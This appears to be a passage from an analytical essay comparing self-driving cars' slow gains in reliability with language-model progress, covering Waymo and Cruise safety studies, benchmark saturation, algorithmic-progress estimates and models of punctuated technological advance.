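Engineers who fix the first group prevent 20,000 failures per million miles and cut the total tenfold. Fixing the second group cuts the total tenfold again but prevents only 2,000 failures, and the engineers still have to deal with 20 situations. Each added nine of reliability therefore takes the same work but brings a smaller visible benefit. The cars also have to drive ten times as far to find enough examples.

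These numbers are invented to fit Karpathy's rule exactly, and the real ones could be better or worse. If the rarer groups contain more situations, each nine takes more work than the last. If the car learns something general, such as keeping away from people in high-visibility jackets, it may handle many situations its engineers never saw. Simulated driving also reduces the road miles needed, but only for situations somebody has thought of.

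The Cruise accident is a good example of a rare situation, because few engineers would think to test what a car does after another driver throws a pedestrian under it. Other situations turn out to be more common than a company hoped. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report, says California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways and the company suspended freeway rides in every market. The state mentioned similar incidents in May. Waymo had already kept its service off freeways for more than two months before resuming at the end of July, so it evidently hadn't solved the problem.

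Karpathy thinks Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that rate, going from a failure every 100 miles to one every 1.3 million, just over four nines, would take seven to ten years. Counting from his perfect ride in 2014, that gives a date between 2021 and 2024. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 and was expanding quickly by 2024, so the estimate fits surprisingly well. But Karpathy was guessing at the number of nines, and the estimate applies Tesla's rate of improvement to Waymo.

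### Safety studies of driverless fleets

There is now good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, although the company produced much of it. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million driverless miles and compared insurance claims against the cars with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Swiss Re's human baseline came from 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. The cars had two injury claims and nine property damage claims, compared with about 26 and 78 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

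A later study, entirely by Waymo's own staff, covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It compared the cars with human drivers on similar roads in the same cities, and adjusted for human crashes not reported to the police. It found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injuries.

Waymo stood to benefit from both results. The results also depend on which human drivers are used for comparison, since police records miss many small crashes and a company can choose which roads to serve. But the differences are too large for modest errors in the comparison to explain, and in the first study, an insurer's claims records, which Waymo doesn't control, support the same conclusion.

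Neither study can show much about deaths. Human drivers would be expected to have about 0.6 fatal injuries in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet that was no safer would have a better than even chance of having none.

Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, worked with researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech to measure how often human ride-hail drivers crashed in San Francisco, using data from 5.6 million miles. In September 2023 Cruise announced that its cars had 65 per cent fewer collisions than the human drivers over their first million driverless miles. An accident the following month ended the service. The collision figure could still have been accurate, because a million miles of driving provides very little information about accidents that unusual.

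California's data provide a rough check on Waymo, although the company supplies them. Hubbard reports 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters available. The regulator counts any contact, however slight, so this rate is not comparable with human crash rates based on police records. According to the same data, Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles. Karpathy had suspected something like this, saying that the companies had moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them".

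### How well the comparison fits language models

Karpathy draws on his years at Tesla when he argues that useful AI agents will take longer than people in the industry expect. His point about demonstrations is hard to dispute. A chatbot that answers ten questions well may get one in a hundred wrong or one in ten thousand, and ten questions are too few to show which. Dostert's sixty sentences in 1954 had the same problem, apart from any question about who picked them.

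METR's time horizons can be used to check whether language models also gain nines of reliability slowly. On the S-shaped curve that METR fits, with its typical steepness of 0.6, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. Each further nine requires tasks about one-fourteenth as long. At a fixed task length, each nine takes nearly four doublings of the horizon. That would take about 26 months at the doubling time METR found for 2019 to early 2025, which is in the middle of Karpathy's range for Tesla, and about 11 months at the fastest rate METR has estimated. The calculation extends the curve well beyond the success rates that METR can measure properly, so it is only weak evidence, but it suggests that language models also have a march of nines, possibly at a quicker pace.

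The incentives to make optimistic forecasts about self-driving cars also apply to AI. Tesla's shares rose 4.2 per cent on the day Musk announced rides with no monitor in the car. Karpathy blames many of the fast predictions about AI on fundraising and the competition for attention. These incentives are a reason to discount a chief executive's date, but they are weak evidence about what the technology will eventually do, since a company with a working product has the same incentive to praise it.

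Self-driving is a weaker comparison for how good a system must be before anyone can use it. Karpathy says that self-driving took so long partly because failures do so much harm, and he accepts that mistakes may matter less in many other jobs. A badly worded draft letter, for example, rarely hurts anyone. But he puts serious software in the same class as driving because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. Patel adds that a human driver goes seven years between mistakes, but a coding agent with the same error rate would make one much sooner because it writes so much.

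Their point is fair for code that goes straight into use, but most text can be checked before it is used. Suppose a report takes an hour to write and ten minutes to check, and a bad draft has to be rewritten from scratch. The job takes 40 minutes on average with a program that is right half the time, and 16 minutes with one that is right nine times in ten. The program saves time as long as it is right more than one time in six. A car that was right even 99 times in 100 would save its supervisor no time, because the supervisor has to watch the whole journey as it happens. This is probably the most important difference between the two technologies. It means language models can earn money, and developers can learn from the models' mistakes, at a much lower level of reliability than is possible with self-driving cars.

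That advantage disappears when checking is slow. If it took 55 minutes to check the report, a program that was right nine times in ten would waste a minute on average. ALPAC found in 1966 that editing had used up the savings from machine translation. People also miss errors, especially in work that looks polished, and autonomous agents are meant to work without anyone reviewing each step. The more a company wants agents to act alone, the more it needs them to be reliable without human checks, as Waymo's cars must be.

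The other big difference is that a language model is easier to copy than a robotaxi service. Each additional robotaxi ride needs a car, and each new city needs permits, depots and some preparation. A developer can offer a finished language model to millions of people almost at once, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, although running it still costs money. Karpathy concedes that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. He still expects law, insurance and public hostility to slow AI down, and asks what the equivalent will be of people putting traffic cones on Waymos.

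Patel also suggests that developers needed much of the decade of delay to teach cars to recognise their surroundings and apply some common sense. Language models now get much of that from pretraining, so using them in a new line of work might be more like taking a finished robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy was not sure how much they really get without further work. The evidence since then is mixed. Agents write most of the code at some laboratories but, by Naam's estimate, are reliable in real research only on tasks of several minutes.

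Karpathy's comparison is therefore a good guide to jobs in which errors have serious consequences and nobody checks the work, but not to how soon people will find language models useful, since hundreds of millions already do.

### Late is different from never

The failed forecasts in the table failed in different ways. Google promised public rides in five years and delivered them in eight. General Motors promised Cruise's service in two years and delivered it in a little over four, but gave up less than three years later. Tesla still has not delivered its million robotaxis, six years after they were due. Doubling each promised wait would have given roughly the right date for Google and General Motors, but one far too early for Tesla.

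By 2021, Waymo's driverless cars were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix. Yet many people wrongly concluded that the whole idea of self-driving cars had failed, because Lyft had sold its self-driving division and most of the deadlines had passed. A missed date is evidence that the forecaster underestimated the work, but only weak evidence that the work can't be done. Whether the measured quantities keep improving after the date is more useful evidence. Waymo's weekly rides grew about tenfold between 2024 and 2026, which would not have happened if the technology had stopped progressing.

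Whether self-driving has arrived depends on the definition. Karpathy means self-driving on such a scale that people no longer need a licence. He objects to saying that it took a decade, since Carnegie Mellon had a truck driving itself in 1986 and the job still isn't done. Self-driving did arrive in 2020 by the standard of Google's 2012 promise.

Karpathy's forecast for AI follows the same pattern. Fortune (2025) reported his view that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual job as well as a person, was at least a decade away. He called himself optimistic in the same interview and said that the remaining problems could be solved, though headlines treated his forecast as a blow to the industry. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* discusses his remark that ten years is five to ten times more pessimistic than what he hears around him, which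 implies that the people around him expected it in one or two years. Google took 1.6 times as long as planned to deliver on its promise to the public, and General Motors took about twice as long, so Karpathy is allowing for a proportionally much longer delay than either.

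## What the cases share, and whether the pace has quickened

Self-driving cars came years later than their makers promised, whereas ChatGPT caught most language researchers unprepared. The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | What was new | Departure from the earlier trend | How long the old method lasted | Who saw it coming | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown–IBM demonstration, 1954 | A computer translated Russian with handwritten rules | None measurable, because there was no earlier trend | Human translation was still cheaper in 1966 | Warren Weaver had promoted the idea in 1949 | Twelve years of funding, then cuts |
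| Statistical translation, 1988 | A program learned from existing translations | In 1993, six months ahead of its main rival in fluency but over a year behind in adequacy | A rule-based system still won one contest in 2016 | Weaver suggested statistics in 1949, but researchers dropped the idea | Researchers switched much faster than quality improved |
| Neural networks and pretraining, 2013 to 2019 | Networks learned from ordinary text before learning a task | BERT was less than a month ahead | Phrase-based translation lasted about three years | SuperGLUE's designers expected slower progress | Records kept rising quickly |
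| GPT-3, 2020 | A model did tasks described in a prompt | Six months to a year in size, one or two years in perplexity | Nearly half of the field's papers still cited BERT in 2021 | OpenAI expected the lower loss, but nobody produced an early forecast of prompting | Larger models and reports of emergent abilities |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 to 2023 | Tuning on people's preferences, then a much larger model | GPT-4 was about 16 months ahead | Researchers dropped some projects within weeks | OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss, but few researchers trusted scale | The record barely moved for a year |
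| Reasoning models, 2024 | Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | Six months ahead at first, 13 months by December | Other models never retook the lead | Researchers knew that written working helped, but many people expected a plateau | Faster progress, at least in mathematics and code |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | A new class of larger model | About four months ahead on Anthropic's index | The basic method did not change | *AI 2027* expected research to double in pace a few months later | Anthropic probably sped up about twofold, the industry much less |
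| Self-driving cars, from 2004 | Cars drove without a person | The best distance rose 18-fold in 19 months, with no earlier trend | Human drivers still do nearly all the driving | Companies did, but mostly years too early | Long delays, then fast growth at Waymo |

In the six cases with an earlier trend, the lead over that trend ranges from almost nothing to about two years. None resembles the jumps of a century or more that AI Impacts found in about a third of the technologies it studied, though a field moving this fast could hardly produce one.

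Forecasters were wrong in both directions. Most people who predicted when a useful product would arrive chose too early a date, while most language researchers in 2022 expected too little from larger models. The best forecasts extended a measured curve, but nobody had a comparable curve for usefulness.

The entries in the column on how long old methods lasted measure different things, though they seem to show that time shrinking from decades to weeks. A company can keep a rule-based translator running for decades because its customers are satisfied with it, while a doctoral student has to drop a project as soon as a free website does the same job.

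### Leaps and lulls

If language technology advanced in leaps separated by lulls, record scores should stall after each leap. They stalled after GPT-4 but kept rising quickly after BERT and o1-preview. The long lull after 1966 followed a cut in funding.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) provides a broader test. The study used a program to sort 1,079 curves of record scores in language and computer vision into three groups by shape. Steady growth was the most common, with 460 curves. Another 378 rose early and then flattened. The least common shape, a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise, still accounted for 241 curves, or 22 per cent. In language tasks, large gains clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. Sometimes a curve was flat because hardly anyone was working on the task.

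Researchers often describe their field as moving in waves. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 of them for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. The interviewees said that an important paper sets off a rush to apply its method to every available task, which Gururaja and colleagues call the "exploit" phase. Most considered this work easy and gave it little prestige, but they granted that it shows where a method works and which obvious ideas fail. Once the easy gains run out, researchers "explore", studying the method's flaws and costs or trying new designs, until one of them finds something that starts another rush. Benchmark scores rise less in this phase, so research can be productive even when scores are improving slowly.

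The interviewees disagreed about which phase scaling belongs to. Some regarded training a larger model as exploitation, because anyone with enough processors could follow a reliable recipe. A minority considered it exploration, because recent large models had shown unexpected abilities and were difficult to build. Like the dispute between Christiano and Branwen over GPT-3, this one depends on whether the results were surprising. The disagreement also makes the cycle nearly useless for forecasting, because predicting the next phase requires knowing the current one.

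These are recollections, mostly from researchers at Western institutions, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out while the interviews were under way. Counts of papers show a smoother change. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) searched 7,650 papers from ten conferences for mentions of language models. The share of papers that mentioned them rose from 35 per cent in mid-2020 to 84 per cent in late 2023, or about five percentage points per conference. Between the last conference of 2022 and the next one, it rose from 69 to 74 per cent, a typical increase. But mentions per paper began rising much faster in 2022, so researchers who already worked with language models were also writing about them more.

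### How long until the next record

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, looked for a general pattern behind sudden advances and slow periods. They collected 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconductors, protein structures, Formula 1 racing, data-science contests and AI benchmarks. For each task, they put the solutions in order and marked each one that beat all earlier solutions.

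The same patterns appeared in all nine domains. Records came in clusters separated by very long gaps. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take. Records became rarer as attempts accumulated, but less quickly than they would if each attempt were an independent draw from a fixed distribution.

Yin and Wang explain this with a simple model in which a solution has many components, each with its own score. An inventor can make a radical reset by drawing new random scores for all the components, or refine the best existing solution by redrawing one component until it improves and then moving on to the next. Each improvement gives the inventor a fresh component to work on, so records tend to come one after another. When the current best is already very good, both kinds of attempt usually fail, and a long wait follows.

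In the model, the chance that the next record takes at least w more attempts is roughly

1 / (1 + w/n) × 1 / (1 + w/q)

where n is the number of attempts so far and q is the number since the last record. After 1,000 attempts, the formula gives these chances:

| The wait lasts at least | Last record 10 attempts ago | Last record 200 attempts ago |
|---|---|---|
| 10 more attempts | 50% | 94% |
| 100 more attempts | 8% | 61% |
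| 1,000 more attempts | 0.5% | 8% |

A recent record is therefore a reason to expect another one soon, while a long wait is a reason to expect more waiting rather than a sign that a breakthrough is due.

But the same clustering makes long-range forecasts less accurate. If records arrived independently and the average task had 100 of them, the standard deviation across tasks would be 10 or less. Yin and Wang find that the standard deviation instead grows roughly in proportion to the average. Some tasks get an early run of records and stay far ahead of other tasks in the same field.

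The model measures the wait for a new record in attempts rather than years. If researchers make ten times as many attempts a year, a ten-year wait shrinks to one year, even though each attempt is no more likely to set a record. The AI data are also thin, covering 385 tasks with an average of 27 algorithms each, and researchers seldom publish failed attempts.

One of the model's predictions fits language models poorly. When the best solutions are secret, the record holder should pull away from its rivals, because only the holder can refine those solutions. Yin and Wang found this in data-science contests. But only four of the ten ECI records from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 came from the company that already held the record.

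M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, measured bursts in calendar time, though for electronic components rather than AI. They followed 29 specifications, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and counted an improvement of about 26 per cent or more between observations as an advance. The burst lasted a single year in 77.8 per cent of cases. On average, that first year supplied 79.3 per cent of the improvement over three years, a share that is bound to be fairly high because every three-year period they examined starts with an advance.

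Progress after o1-mini was less concentrated in a single jump. Its 6.6-point gain on the ECI was a third of the 20 points the record score rose between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, just over a year later. The comparison is rough because an index of benchmark scores is not a physical specification, but it gives no sign that reasoning models made one leap and then stalled.

### How much came from a few large inventions

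Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how quickly pretraining methods had improved by comparing the perplexity of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their scaling law treats a better method as if it made the model or its training text larger:

loss = A / (N × e^(aY))^α + B / (D × e^(bY))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text, and Y is the number of years since a starting date. a and b are the rates at which methods improve. If a new method lets a network match an older one twice its size, the formula treats the new network as having twice as many parameters as it does.

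The fitted rates imply that the computation needed to reach a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over 2014 to 2023, the central estimate implies a roughly 22,000-fold reduction. The amount of computation that developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period.

Ho and colleagues then divided the credit using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Larger models and more text accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement, and better methods for 5 to 40 per cent. The share from methods was 41 per cent between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, but only 7 per cent between an early Transformer and GPT-3.

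They also estimated that the gain from the Transformer was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much computation, or to about two years of progress in methods. The estimate's interval is wide, from 3.3 to 45.7 times. Because the formula assumes smooth improvement, it is poorly suited to finding other jumps.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments instead. They removed or replaced individual improvements in a small Transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so all the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older network called an LSTM, reduced computation by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

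That is a long way from 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at one level of performance to 29 times at a better one. They extended the curves to the budgets of 2023 and got the following estimates:

| Improvement | Saving in computation | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
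|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The Transformer and the better balance DeepMind used for Chinchilla together account for 88 per cent of the total. Gundlach and colleagues argue from this that methods advance more by rare leaps than smooth trends suggest.

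A single leap of this kind can look like years of steady progress. In one of their calculations, the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, only because developers use more computation. An initial advantage of 10 times would become 115 times after five years without another invention. Someone who compared each year's best model with an LSTM would see rapid progress in methods, even if a comparison with an earlier Transformer showed none.

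This helps explain why the two papers give the Transformer such different shares of progress in methods, about 20 per cent and 72 per cent. Computation grew steadily over the years Ho and colleagues studied, so their formula could easily have counted gains from using the Transformer at a larger scale as gains from new inventions. They mention this weakness.

The higher figure is also uncertain, since Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. They extend the LSTM curve to budgets many thousands of times larger, so a small error in its slope can change the result a lot. The total also leaves out improvements in training text and in ways of dividing words into tokens. The Transformer was clearly the most important invention in pretraining during this period, but the 72 per cent figure is much less certain than it looks.

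Even the Transformer is a modest jump compared with progress from all sources. If methods improved 2.7-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and training computation grew 4.1-fold a year, the combined improvement was about 11-fold a year. At that rate, the Transformer's 7.2-fold gain equals ten months of progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning training helped as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, which equals just under a year of progress at the same rate. This is close to the gap between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which was also about a year's progress.

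### Intervals between generations

The main generations of language technology began in 1954 (rules), 1988 (statistics), 2014 (neural translation), 2018 (pretraining) and 2024 (reasoning), at intervals of 34, 26, 4 and 6 years. New methods have come to dominate more quickly since 2014, but the most recent interval was longer than the one before it.

Four intervals are a very small sample, and their lengths depend on the dates chosen. Starting the neural generation with word2vec in 2013 lengthens one interval and shortens another. People also remember recent changes in more detail. If BERT had appeared in 1971, few histories would give it its own generation, but many researchers still working today had to rebuild their projects around it.

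Switching methods has also become easier. One person interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues used to spend about 90 per cent of their time rewriting other people's programs. Researchers now share software and pretrained models, and interviewees said new students could start work within weeks instead of six months. In 2021, 46.7 per cent of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT. Only two other papers had ever been cited by more than 20 per cent of the archive's papers in a year. A good method can therefore take over the field much faster than before, even if researchers don't discover good methods more often.

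### The lives of benchmarks

Benchmarks seem to be stronger evidence of a faster pace. An interviewee said researchers spent about 20 years gradually improving part-of-speech tagging. By contrast, FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, lasted about 14 months, from July 2025 to September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

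But GLUE, from 2018, had lasted less than 15 months before a machine passed its human baseline, and SuperGLUE lasted 20 months by the same standard. These endings aren't strictly comparable, since passing a human baseline is different from answering nearly every question correctly. Still, the examples suggest that benchmark lifespans shortened mostly before 2018, so they don't show that progress has sped up since then.

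In a podcast, Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one of the speakers put the life of most current benchmarks at months, and of very good ones at a year or two. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation more systematically on 60 language benchmarks. They compared the best score with the fifth best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

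saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the leading models' scores are too close to separate reliably. To limit the influence of very large tests, the standard error is calculated as if a test of 400 questions had 20. On that 400-question test, scores of 90 and 86 per cent give an index of 0.86, and scores of 90 and 70 per cent give 0.07.

Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as highly saturated if its index is at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. The share was 42.9 per cent among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 per cent among those more than five years old. If all benchmarks saturated at the same slow rate, the gap between the two groups should have been much larger.

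Faster saturation could explain this pattern, but so could the selection of tests. The sample consists largely of tests that developers still report, and they tend to stop reporting a test once every good model gets nearly full marks. Old tests that saturated quickly are therefore more likely to be missing from the sample. The index can also be high when the five best models do equally badly, so a high value does not always mean that models have mastered a test.

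Developers can also shorten a benchmark's useful life by training on similar problems once it becomes important, and scores may then rise much faster than general ability. Akhtar and colleagues think that repeated optimisation against fixed tests makes the leading models harder to tell apart, although their data can't prove it. Keeping the questions private didn't seem to help, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. The researchers also cite OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the code in training.

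Test designers often choose questions that the best current models only just fail, because these are the most useful for comparing the next few models. If the questions are also similar in difficulty, models will soon go from failing most of them to passing most of them. The S-shaped curve behind the ECI shows how much this matters. Suppose that ability rises by a constant 0.55 units a year:

| Steepness of the test | Time for the best score to go from 5% to 95% |
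|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 years |
| 3 | 3.6 years |
| 5 | 2.1 years |

The pace of progress is identical in all three rows. A steeper test covers a narrower range of ability, so models pass through it sooner. If newer benchmarks are steeper, as Lewis argues, some of the shortening comes from test design.

Tagging's long life also exaggerates the contrast. Scores rose slowly for years, partly because the answer key contained so many mistakes, and work on the task began with few researchers and slow computers. So the fact that tagging lasted 20 years and a mathematics test lasted 14 months doesn't imply that language technology now improves 17 times as fast.

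Benchmarks usually consist of short text questions that are easy to mark and that human experts answer better than models. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls this format obsolete and suggests changing one feature at a time, for example by using images or much longer tasks. Such tests may last longer, but they cost more to make, which is one reason why so many benchmarks are the type that models saturate fastest.

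### Progress relative to money and people

The faster rise in the record ECI score since 2024 is better evidence of a quicker pace than how long individual tests remain useful. But more spending can also speed up a field.

Training computation for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, according to the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, or tenfold about every 20 months. If that growth stayed constant, the ECI's old rate of 8 points a year equals about 13 points per tenfold increase in computation, and its newer rate of 14 points a year equals about 23. Developers would then have been getting more progress from the same growth in computation.

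The calculation leaves out the extra computation that reasoning models use to answer questions, and the experiments that never become products. Companies publish too little about either to show how much of the improvement would remain if both were included.

Ho and colleagues found in their 2025 work on the ECI that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach a given capability. The 2024 estimate, based on perplexity, was 2.7 times. The difference does not establish that research has doubled in speed, because benchmark scores also benefit from improvements made after pretraining, which the perplexity study was not designed to measure. A fair test of whether progress has sped up would apply one method to both periods.

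The number of researchers has also grown. Gururaja and colleagues counted 715 authors in the field's main conferences and journals in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022, an average increase of about 8 per cent a year. Zhu and Rzeszotarski report that the archive of these papers doubled in size between 2018 and 2023.

The pace of improvement in pretraining methods changed surprisingly little, given how many more people were working in the field. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues compared the rate of improvement before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Methods improved somewhat faster after each of these years, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, and the study could easily have missed a moderate speed-up.

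If the rate changed only a little while the number of researchers multiplied, the average researcher contributed less to it. That inference is rough, because most authors at language conferences don't work on pretraining, and many pretraining researchers work for companies that publish little. But it is a reason not to treat a rising ECI as evidence that research has become easier.
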